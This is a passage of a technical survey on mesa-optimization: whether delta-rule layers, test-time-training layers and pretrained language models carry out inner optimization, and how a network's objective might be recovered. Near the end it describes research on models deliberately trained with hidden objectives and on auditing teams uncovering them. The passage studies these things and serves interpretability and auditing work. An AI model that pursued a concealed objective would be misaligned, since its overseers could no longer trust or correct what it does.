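Two models from autumn 2025 brought the delta rule into large language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one layer of gated softmax attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses the same three-to-one ratio with its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) notes that Moonshot found this ratio best for a fixed amount of computation, with a one-to-one ratio close behind.

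Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. Kimi's announcement shows the same three-to-one ratio. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calls the model essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. Fireworks' Ember-1 inherited the design in September, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026).

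Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* puts 15 models in this general class, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 27B and Solar Open 2. Not all of them use the delta rule. Ling 2.5, for instance, uses Lightning attention, which Miras places under the dot-product objective. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes a team that went back to regular attention because linear attention had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

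These models are hybrids. Even when most layers use the delta rule, about one in four uses softmax attention, which has no hand-written objective.

### More optimization and worse results

Liu and colleagues increased the number of inner gradient steps in trained LaCT models. The inner loss fell, but the models became worse at predicting text and at rendering a scene from a new viewpoint. If a TTT layer works by fitting values to keys, the better fit should have helped the network, or at least done no harm.

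They then retrained the networks from scratch with the inner updates reversed, so that each step increased the inner loss. The LaCT language model's perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the original, and the ViTTT image classifier's accuracy was 79.61%, compared with 79.34%. The reversed model was slightly worse at view rendering. Replacing the queries with the keys also changed little, giving a perplexity of 16.18 and an accuracy of 79.18%, although a memory's output should depend on the query.

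Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers don't memorize pairs at all and are better understood as linear attention. Their main theorem covers any inner model whose last layer is linear and has no bias. After one gradient step on a loss $\mathcal L$, its output for a query is

$$\phi'(q)\left(W+\phi(k)^\top g\right),\qquad g=-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f(k)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features that the earlier layers compute before and after the step. (Their vectors are rows.) This has the form of linear attention, with $\phi(k)$ as the key and $g$ as the value. Reversing the gradient reverses $g$, and the learned projections can compensate. The formula also explains why keys can replace queries: the features change during the step, so the same vector can play two roles. In LaCT, the branch of ordinary attention may also take over some of the retrieval.

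Simplifying the LaCT layer piece by piece supported the theorem. Updating only the last layer of the inner model improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. After everything else that distinguishes LaCT from standard linear attention was removed, including momentum and learned step sizes, perplexity was 16.80. Most of the optimizer was therefore unnecessary for this task.

A linear attention layer itself performs a gradient step, so a proof that a TTT layer has the form of linear attention describes the same computation in other words. For squared error, the "value" in this form is $g=\eta\,(v-f(k))$, which includes the memory's current prediction, $f(k)$. The theorem still holds, but the layer corrects what it stored earlier, which plain linear attention doesn't do.

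The experiment with additional steps is hard to interpret too. Training had adapted the rest of the network to a particular number of steps, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch. MesaNet shows the opposite pattern, possibly for the same reason. It was trained with 30 solver steps, and using fewer raised its loss, especially late in the sequence, although an average of about nine sufficed when each head stopped as soon as its solution was accurate enough. A fairer comparison retrains the network for each number of steps. Gated linear attention is in effect MesaNet retrained with no solver steps, and its perplexity was 0.16 higher than MesaNet's. In that case, minimizing the written loss more thoroughly did improve the predictions slightly.

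### Why ascent can work as well as descent

Hu proved that gradient ascent and descent on the dot-product objective are the same up to a relabelling of the weights. LaCT and ViTTT both use this objective, so the result with reversed updates is weaker evidence against the written objective than it looks.

Let the inner model be $f(x)=W\,h(x;\Theta)$, where both $W$ and $\Theta$ are fast weights, and let the network multiply the layer's output by a matrix $P$. The objective is $-v^\top W h(k;\Theta)$. Writing $h$ for $h(k;\Theta)$ and $J$ for its derivative with respect to $\Theta$, the gradients are

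$$\nabla_W=-v\,h^\top,\qquad \nabla_\Theta=-J^\top W^\top v .$$

The gradient for $W$ does not contain $W$, and the gradient for $\Theta$ changes sign when $W$ does. Now compare a network that ascends from $(W,\Theta,P)$ with one that descends from $(-W,\Theta,-P)$. After one step the ascending network has

$$W^{+}=W-\eta\,v\,h^\top,\qquad \Theta^{+}=\Theta-\eta\,J^\top W^\top v .$$

For the descending network, the same step gives

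$$-W+\eta\,v\,h^\top=-W^{+},\qquad \Theta+\eta\,J^\top(-W)^\top v=\Theta^{+}.$$

The two networks again have opposite $W$ and equal $\Theta$, so the argument repeats at every later step. Their outputs agree throughout because $(-P)(-W)=PW$.

The proof holds only if the last layer has no bias and any further operation on the gradient, such as normalization, flips the sign of its output when the sign of its input flips. In ViTTT, the ascent option reverses only one of two branches, so the relabelling must apply only to that branch. Hu also points out that a matching set of weights can exist without two separate training runs finding it.

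Suppose the conditions hold exactly. If the ascending network starts training from the mirror image of the descending network's initial weights, the gradients of the base objective are also mirrored, and common optimizers such as Adam keep the two runs mirrored throughout training. Random initial weights are usually as likely as their mirror images, so the two kinds of network should perform equally well on average, whether or not these layers store anything. The difference between 16.19 and 16.43 would then only reflect chance.

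### Squared error breaks the symmetry

The gradient of squared error contains the current prediction $Wk$, so the proof fails. With a key of 1, a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, descent from zero gives weights of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which approach the target. Ascent gives $-1$, $-2.5$ and $-4.75$. Reversing the readout's sign makes the first ascent step match descent, as with the single attention layer, but the ascent weights then keep moving away from the target.

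Hu tested whether the sign of the inner gradient step matters, using a small classifier with plain squared error as its inner loss. Each task has eight classes, 12 labelled examples and one query. Three runs trained from scratch with descent averaged 79.5% accuracy, and three with ascent averaged 70.4%. Both are well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so a network can still learn a lot when its layer moves away from the minimum of the stated loss. One likely reason is that 12 examples spread over eight classes rarely repeat a class more than once or twice. The two rules differ in the prediction term, which has little effect when the memory holds nothing yet for a class. Hu tested only this one small configuration and doesn't claim that language models would show the same gap.

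The released TTT language models also depart from the plain formula. Their code subtracts the key from the target and normalizes the memory's prediction before comparing the two. At the start of training, the normalized prediction $\hat z$ has a fixed length, apart from a tiny numerical constant. For a target $u$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat z-u\rVert^2=-\hat z^\top u+\tfrac12\lVert\hat z\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2 ,$$

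and the last two terms don't depend on the fast weights. The designers wrote squared error, but the untrained layer in effect has a dot-product objective on normalized predictions. Training then gives the components of the prediction unequal scales, and the missing term returns. Hu found that in three trained models, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction had on average 25% to 32% of the length of the whole gradient.

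To find out what this part contributes, Hu changed the inner updates of two finished models without retraining them and measured their perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Change to the inner updates | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

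Without updates, the perplexity is 4.2 to 4.5 times higher, so these networks rely heavily on what their layers store. Reversing the sign is far worse than storing nothing. This doesn't conflict with the retrained networks of Liu and colleagues, because here the other weights weren't adjusted after the reversal. Reversing the output of any important component would probably ruin a finished model, so this result isn't evidence that the networks pursue the written objective.

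Removing the prediction term raises the perplexity by just under 3%. Rescaling the remaining gradient to its original length barely changes this increase, so the shorter gradient isn't the cause. So on this text, the models depend much more on storing new values than on the explicit correction that distinguishes squared error from a dot product. But a single novel may rarely require a model to revise what it stored, and the models may have seen this one in training. The remaining update also depends on the memory's state through the normalization, so it may still do some correcting. Hu suggests a direct test in which a fact changes partway through the prompt.

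### How much of the network the written objective covers

The designer specifies the form of the loss. Ordinary training sets the rest, including the matrices that turn tokens into keys and values, the step sizes, the rate of forgetting and how later layers use the output. Training shapes the regression problems so that their solutions help predict the next token. The base objective does not reward a low inner loss in itself, since a mesa-layer whose values were all zero would minimize its loss perfectly but contribute nothing to the prediction.

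Von Oswald and colleagues write that base training discovers MesaNet's objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a MesaNet layer is an optimizer by design, but part of its objective is learned. The learned parts also vary within one network. In almost every layer, one or two heads had regressions that became harder to solve as the text went on, while the other heads' regressions stayed easy. The heads with harder regressions often applied no forgetting. All heads use the same formula but fit different data over different stretches of text.

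A written objective is reliable ground truth for a single layer's update rule, provided someone has checked the code. The normalization in the TTT models shows why that check is needed. If a method's result is that a DeltaNet layer descends squared error on its newest key and value, we can check whether it is right. For LaCT, no method could determine the sign from the layer's outputs, because the symmetry makes both signs consistent with them.

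The formula doesn't provide the same check for the network as a whole. Kimi K3 combines many delta-rule memories with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and their weights were trained to improve the model's final output, which none of the inner losses includes. Someone who knew all the inner losses could compute how each memory changes from token to token, but would still need to find out what the keys and values represent to explain what the model uses its memories for.

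## In-context learning in pretrained language models

In December 2022, two groups proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues stated their hypothesis for any transformer trained to predict sequences, which includes language models, but they tested it on small regression networks. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a GPT model reading examples in its prompt is in effect fine-tuning itself on those examples. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still calls the mechanism of in-context learning in language models an open question.

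### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues start from a linear layer with weights $W_0$ that gradient descent has changed by $\Delta W$. Each training example adds to $\Delta W$ the product of an error signal $e_i$ and its input $x_i'$, so the layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x = W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i'^\top x).$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then run the argument backwards. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the example tokens $x_i'$ from the rest of the prompt. The head's output for a query vector $q$ becomes

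$$\left(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}\right)q,\qquad \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}=\sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^\top ,$$

where $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is what the head would apply without any examples. They call the values $W_Vx_i'$ "meta-gradients".

This rewriting works for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights, so it is no evidence of learning. In the first equation, $e_i$ is the derivative of a loss. In the second, nothing ties $W_Vx_i'$ to a loss that has to do with the task. One can always supply a loss afterwards, since $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is a gradient step on the dot-product objective with the head's own values as labels. But a head whose values were useless would descend its own version of that objective just as well. In the regression networks, by contrast, the trained value matrix picks out the label, and von Oswald and colleagues checked this in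 the weights. (GPT models also keep the softmax that the algebra drops.)

The evidence for the claim is therefore experimental. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as the prompt. They list four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share. Three (the same examples, the same order and an effect only on keys and values) follow from how they set up the fine-tuning, and the fourth is the claim itself, that both perform gradient descent.

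The measurements are more informative, but they give the claim little support. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model classified 70.5% of inputs correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Averaged over the datasets, the prompted model was right on 86% of the inputs that fine-tuning had corrected. On SST2 this overlap was 92%, about the same as the prompted model's accuracy on all inputs, so it doesn't require a shared mechanism. On some other datasets the overlap was well above overall accuracy, but inputs that a little fine-tuning can correct may just be easy ones.

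Dai and colleagues also compared how the two procedures changed the outputs of the attention layers. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. Random changes are a weak baseline, because any two changes that help with the same task may resemble each other more than either resembles noise.

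### Untrained models and reordered examples

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting the output without examples. After this scaling, the subtraction no longer fully removes the original output, so unrelated changes can look alike. Two random changes, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output, get a similarity of 0.25, higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average over the six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

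They then ran the same test on models with random weights. An untrained model has not learned to learn in context, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning can't come from a mesa-optimizer that training produced. They compared the changes in attention outputs and, separately, the changes in the attention scores before the softmax:

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Scores, trained | Scores, untrained |
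|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. This is fair for the outputs, where the trained model is ahead on only one dataset, but too strong for the attention scores, where the trained model is clearly ahead on three.

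Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the claim. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient depends on all the layers after it. In a forward pass, a layer receives information only from the layers before it, so it can't compute that gradient. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity of the outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and of the attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. Both remain low, and they could not rule out that the variant scored better merely because it makes larger updates.

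Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, but language models are known to be sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can be applied to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply with an experiment that put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The prompted model's outputs varied more than those of models fine-tuned with full-batch descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam. However, the fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes, and the fine-tuned models became less sensitive to order as training went on. A model processes its prompt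 only once, so a single pass would be a fairer comparison.

Their comparison of output distributions doesn't depend on order in this way. For each test input, they compared the models' ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. The gap was similar whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where they guessed an inner model might be.

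Shen and colleagues also point out that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need over 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, but that far fewer are even close to zero. This argument is weaker because, if we rotate the coordinates of the token vectors, the same layer performs the same gradient step with matrices that have hardly any zeros.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. They are less relevant to the regression finding because, as Deutch and colleagues stress, "gradient descent" means different things in the two cases. Dai and colleagues mean descent on the transformer's own weights, whereas in the regression networks the descent acts on a small linear model that exists only in the activations. A language model could contain many such small models without resembling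 a fine-tuned copy of itself, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search everywhere such a model might be.

### An exact weight update without a known loss

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoid the approximations in the earlier algebra. They consider a transformer block, an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the query token alone and $a_C$ its output when the context comes first. They ask which change to $W$ would have the same effect as the context. The smallest one is

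$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa_C$. The matrix $\Delta W$ is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

Suppose $W=(3,1)$, $a=(1,0)$ and $a_C=(1,2)$. The MLP then receives 3 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives $\Delta W=(2,0)$, so the changed weights $(5,1)$ turn $a$ into 5. For another query, whose attention output without context is $(0,1)$, the changed weights still give 1, whatever effect the context would have had on that query. Each query therefore needs its own update. In the linear regression networks, one vector $w$ summarizes the context and is used for all queries, which is much closer to what we would ordinarily call learning a model. Dherin and colleagues can approximate the separate updates by a single one, and in a one-layer regression transformer this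 approximation also worked for new queries when they fitted it to enough queries.

They also describe the updates as gradient descent. As the context grows by one token, the required weights change by some matrix $G_i$, and this change is a gradient step with learning rate $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W)=-\tfrac1h\operatorname{tr}(G_i^\top W).$$

They acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written in this way. The formula for the weights is exact, but it contains no objective that could be known beforehand. Writing down the loss requires already knowing $G_i$, so the loss can't predict the update. The loss is also different at every token and, because it is linear, has no minimum unless it is constant.

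The network also does not carry out the update, which Dherin and colleagues describe as part of an equivalent computation that is "never performed on the hardware". Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the process inside the system, so an equivalence between inputs and outputs does not satisfy their definition. The equivalence also holds for untrained weights and when a recurrent network replaces the attention layer.

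In the special case of linear attention with suitable hand-chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues show that the update is one gradient step on the least-squares loss. They also trained a transformer on regression and fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples that they put in the prompt. The implicit updates from the prompt and the explicit updates from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions and lowered the test error in similar ways. This is reasonable evidence that the implicit updates are useful in that regression network, but it doesn't show what a language model's updates achieve.

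Later papers bring the equivalence closer to real language models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position, every block and standard layer normalization, and confirms it numerically on regression transformers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers designs such as Gemma and Llama, which lack a bias term that the first proof needed. In this version, the context is equivalent to a rank-one change to each of two MLP matrices plus a change to a normalization scale. When these changes were applied to Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters, the altered models without the prompt generated the same tokens as the originals with it, and gave almost the same output scores, as long as the changes were recomputed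 for every token.

The main test prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. It contains no examples or labels for a regression to fit, yet the equivalence still holds. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output. They choose rank-one changes, spread over the layers, because these are small and easy to study.

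### Recognizing a task and learning one

Regression prompts and language prompts also differ in how much of the needed information they contain. A regression prompt contains all the information about its hidden vector, because the researchers draw a new vector for each prompt. A language prompt might pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", then give "house". No learning rule could derive "casa" from those two pairs alone. A language model can answer because it learned Spanish in training, and the examples only indicate that it should translate.

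Several results suggest that examples in text prompts often help a model recognize a task it already knows. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which replacing the correct labels with random ones often reduced accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks, whereas a least-squares fit to random labels would be useless. The fine-tuning experiments by Shen and colleagues also support this view. LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on eight examples reached accuracies of 36% to 49% on four datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that the prompted model recognizes the task and draws on what it already knows.

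A network that learns in context might contain a compact representation of the task. Deutch and colleagues mention two papers from 2023 that explain in-context learning as compressing the examples into a "task vector" or "function vector", which then steers the model. According to Rød and colleagues, one of these papers, by Todd and colleagues, found that a small number of attention heads carry such vectors across a range of tasks. They also report that Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models depend mainly on the function-vector heads when they learn from a few examples. Induction heads may be a precursor that appears earlier in training. The implicit updates partly fit this picture. In blocks with skip connections, part of the update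 is a vector added to the output, which Dherin and colleagues compare to task or function vectors.

A network could produce a function vector without an inner objective, by mapping features of the prompt directly to a known task without any search. It could also score known tasks by how well they fit the examples, which would give it something like an inner objective. That would resemble the regression networks that average over a memorized list of training tasks. The evidence on function vectors shows where the information about the task travels, but not how the network arrived at it.

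### A language model on numerical regression

Numerical prompts remove most of this ambiguity, because the model can't have memorized the answers. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an informal blog post, tested the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a nonlinear function of four variables. Each of the 100 prompts listed 25 examples as plain text, and the model had to supply the missing output. The post compared the model's predictions with those of more than twenty standard methods, including ridge regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar examples.

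On about half of the prompts, the model's squared error was 20% to 30% lower than that of the best standard method. On the rest, its error was within 10% of that of nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours fits curved functions without optimizing anything, and kernel ridge regression, another method in the comparison, has a closed-form solution. This undermines the post's argument that success at nonlinear regression hints at internal optimization because such problems have no closed-form solution. The similarity to nearest neighbours suggests retrieval at least as much as descent, like the copying that Zhang and Gilpin found in pretrained forecasting models.

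The experiment shows that a model trained on text can use unfamiliar numerical data in its prompt, but the model's errors on a single function aren't enough to identify which algorithm it uses. That would require prompts on which the candidate algorithms make different predictions, as in the hijacking attacks on regression transformers.

### Classification, interference and scores

Language models choose among discrete tokens, and training scores them by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the one-layer theory to this loss. Their small networks, which are not language models, classify points on a sphere from labelled examples. If $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class, one gradient step from zero on the cross-entropy gives the query the class scores

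$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

(The full gradient also contains the initial guess that all classes are equally likely, but this adds the same amount to every class score, so it doesn't affect the prediction.) The ambiguity between least squares and the dot-product objective in a single linear layer therefore extends to a third loss.

With softmax attention, the class scores become a weighted vote of the example labels, in which examples closer to the query count more. Dragutinović and colleagues show that this is also a gradient step, taken on features of the inputs rather than the raw inputs, with a learning rate that falls when many examples lie near the query. Trained layers behaved as this analysis predicts. But a soft version of nearest neighbours also computes a weighted vote, so for one softmax layer, gradient descent and retrieval can be the same computation.

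Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables, never mixing the two in one sequence, and then tested them on prompts that switched from one to the other partway through. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks predicted the quadratic function. Additional quadratic examples helped, but each helped less than the one before.

A least-squares objective that gives all pairs equal weight would produce this pattern. If a network fits linear and quadratic terms together to the whole context, its prediction in long contexts approaches the average of the two functions, weighted by their shares of the examples. After equal numbers of each, the expected squared error is half the variance of the labels; with twice as many quadratic examples as linear ones, it is still about 22% of that variance. Other mechanisms could give a similar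 curve, and the training order also mattered. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest on quadratic queries, while those trained on a random mixture were the least robust. Rød and colleagues also cite a test of the language model Vicuna-13B, whose accuracy on questions about short stories fell from 100% to around 75% as the number of stories in the prompt rose from one to eight. Some kind of interference therefore occurs in language models too, but answering questions about stories is mostly retrieval, so the result is weak evidence for a regression objective.

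Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, propose a different objective for a different kind of prompt. The prompt lists several outputs for the same input, each with a score, and asks for a better one. They compare the model's response to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. With weights chosen by hand, a linear attention layer can add

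$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,y_i$$

to its internal state, where $r_i$ is the score of output $i$ and $y_i$ the vector that represents it. This equals a REINFORCE step only if the scores average zero and the output layer is the identity. Kaneko and Baldwin call the general relation a structural analogy.

They also tested it on pretrained models, which most of the theoretical work does not do. In five models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, outputs with higher scores gained more probability. The rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.71 on a reading comprehension task and between 0.52 and 0.74 on school mathematics. It vanished when they shuffled the scores. The prompts listed outputs from the lowest score to the highest, so position may explain part of the correlation. But erasing the activations at the score tokens in the late layers sharply reduced the correlation, which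 indicates that the models use the scores.

The changes in probability also had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with those from one actual REINFORCE step. This is weak evidence for a gradient, because any process that favours highly scored outputs would produce a positive similarity, even one that only follows the instruction to do better. The experiments are more interesting because whoever writes the prompt supplies the scores, and could presumably reward brevity instead of accuracy. Nostalgebraist objected that the regression transformer has a single loss that nobody can replace. A prompt seems able to give a language model a new goal, but no one can yet write down what the model computes from it.

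## Testing objective-recovery methods on these networks

Methods for recovering a model's objective can be tested on small transformers trained on linear regression because we know what these networks optimize, though with much more certainty in some cases than in others. The same test isn't possible on a language model that gets a new goal from a prompt, because nobody can write down what it optimizes.

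| Network | Who set the inner objective | Evidence for it | Off-distribution | Correct answer for a recovery method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer | Training | Exact formula for the trained weights | The formula holds on every prompt, though accuracy does not | Every objective with the same first step, plus the preconditioner |
| Several linear attention layers | Training | Weights in the simplest networks, a fitted algorithm in others | Mostly holds; the procedure diverges on large inputs | Least squares, with changes to the inputs listed separately |
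| Next-state predictors | Training | Regular weights, probes, error curves | Holds, but regression prompts add false pairs | Least squares over all neighbouring pairs |
| Standard transformers on regression | Training, including its choice of tasks | Predictions on familiar prompts | Fails outside the training subspace | Disputed |
| Layers with a built-in loss | A designer sets the form, training the rest | The code | Holds for the layer's update rule | The written loss, with either sign where both give the same outputs |
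| Pretrained language models | Unknown whether one exists | Loose analogies and weak similarities | Unknown | None available |

In the first row, a method that returned only "least squares" would give a more specific answer than the network supports, because the dot-product objective leads to the same single step.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) makes the fourth row look worse. A 12-layer transformer learned to solve problems with 20 examples and five unknowns, and was then tested on targets from a different distribution. The spectra of the input matrices, which determine how fast gradient descent converges, stayed the same. A network that ran gradient descent should therefore have generalized well, but the transformer generalized poorly. A model with a different kind of layer, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar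 targets. The two models would make a useful pair of test items, since both solve the training problems but only one generalizes as a solver should.

### Proposals for detecting objectives

*High level interpretability* defines an internal objective as the criterion by which a network's action-selection mechanism picks actions, a definition broad enough to include the constant that stores a thermostat's ideal temperature. According to the post, an objective should have two detectable properties: it contains information about the target, and the parts of the network that select actions use it. The maze experiments tested only for the first. The researchers had no way to locate the action-selecting parts, so they assumed these were in the middle and later layers. The method also failed for the network that heads to the top right corner, because all the networks tracked that corner.

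The post originally treated probe accuracy as a measure of how much information a layer has about the cheese. A commenter objected that processing can't add information, so the raw image always contains at least as much about the cheese as any later layer. Probes measure how easily a simple model can extract the information. This distinction also matters for regression networks. A least-squares network's target, the weight vector that minimizes squared error, is implicit in the context from the start, and any accurate method of computing it makes it easier to decode.

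*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposes studying search itself more closely, using small GPT-2-like models that learn to find shortest paths through mazes. Researchers understand both this problem and its solutions well.

The most successful recovery of a planted objective so far was in a language model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three succeeded, using behavioural attacks, analysis of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are easier to interpret. However, the objective had been planted in the training data that was searched, and the teams only had to describe it in words, which is easier to get roughly right than a formula.

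The result may also depend on how Anthropic planted the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that acquired a behaviour through later fine-tuning with models that acquired it during more realistic, integrated training. It also included 96 variants trained on other models' outputs. The models fine-tuned later were often the easiest to interpret. Much of the variation in interpretability remained after controlling for how strongly each model showed the behaviour.

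No published study appears to have run an objective-recovery method on a regression transformer, but there is work on recovering algorithms. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. It converts a network into a finite state machine, then searches for simple formulas that describe the machine's transitions. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, but it relies on Boolean or integer formulas, so it isn't suited to regression, where the internal quantities vary continuously.

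Lutz and colleagues came closest to recovering an objective from the networks discussed here. By simplifying trained weights, they extracted the same two-line update rule from three kinds of network: one without restrictions, one with narrow attention layers and one whose data was split across several machines. Their procedure returns only the update rule, not an objective.

### From an update rule to an objective

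Even a perfectly extracted update rule doesn't determine the objective. With the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a least-squares step turns the weight $w$ into $0.75w+0.5$. Someone who found this rule in a network could describe it as descent on the least-squares loss, or as descent on twice that loss with half the learning rate. It is also descent on $(w-2)^4$ with a step size of $1/\left(16(w-2)^2\right)$. All these functions have their minimum at 2, where the rule stops changing the weight. They differ in how much higher they are at other weights, which can't be determined from the rule for this prompt.

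Contradictory examples help distinguish between possible objectives. Suppose three examples all have the input 1, with labels 0, 0 and 3. Squared error is lowest when the weight is 1, the mean of the labels, and absolute error when it is 0, the median. The fourth power of the error is lowest at about 1.33. A recovery method therefore needs prompts that no weight can fit exactly, because on noiseless data the same weights minimize all these losses. Much of the work on regression transformers uses noiseless data.

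### Checking a hypothesis is easier

Most of the studies started from a hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed a layer that takes a gradient step, then compared it with a trained one. Their hypothesis specified the loss, the variable being optimized, the starting point and the number of steps, which left only the learning rate to fit. A recovery method has to find all of these without assuming that the network fits a line, or that it optimizes anything.

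Inverse optimization, a field of applied mathematics, has long studied how to infer an agent's objective from its decisions. Applying a common approach from this field to a neural network requires large assumptions. According to *From Inverse Optimization to Feasibility to ERM* (2024), the approach assumes that the agent is rational and that the form of its utility function is known, so only the parameters must be inferred.

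A method that assumes decisions are optimal would reject the least-squares loss for the one-layer network, because the network's weight after one step from zero is 0.5, while least squares gives 2. If the method tried ridge regression instead, it would find a perfect fit with a penalty of 15, since $10/(5+15)=0.5$. The fit would stay perfect however the labels changed, because both formulas reduce to $0.05\,(y_1+2y_2)$, so only a change to the inputs could reveal the error. For example, if the second input is 3 and its label 6, one gradient step gives 1, and ridge regression with the same penalty gives 0.8.

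*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) describes several ways to score a candidate objective. One measures how well the candidate predicts the decisions, and another measures how far from optimal the decisions would be under it. The score that matters most here is the identifiability loss, which researchers could calculate on these networks because it requires knowing the true objective.

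A check can also mislead when the method a network uses isn't among the candidates. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* examined the layers of Llama 3 to see where the model began to favour one standard method's prediction over another's, such as nearest neighbours over linear regression. The preference changed sharply around layers 27 to 31. But a model that used neither method would still favour one of the two numbers. Akyürek and colleagues had a similar problem when ridge regression best described some of their shallow networks, even though the training data didn't justify a penalty.

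### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Each kind of check has characteristic blind spots.

Comparing outputs cannot rule out any hypothesis that is accurate on the tested prompts. One of Hagiwara's networks apparently computed the closed-form solution, but its error was almost the same as that of four gradient steps. The problem grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the hypothesis. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* made this one of its complaints about GD++. The post also found it suspicious that one-layer networks use plain gradient descent if GD++ is better. But GD++ changes the inputs to help the next layer, and a one-layer network has no next layer, so the hypothesis predicts that GD++ will be absent there.

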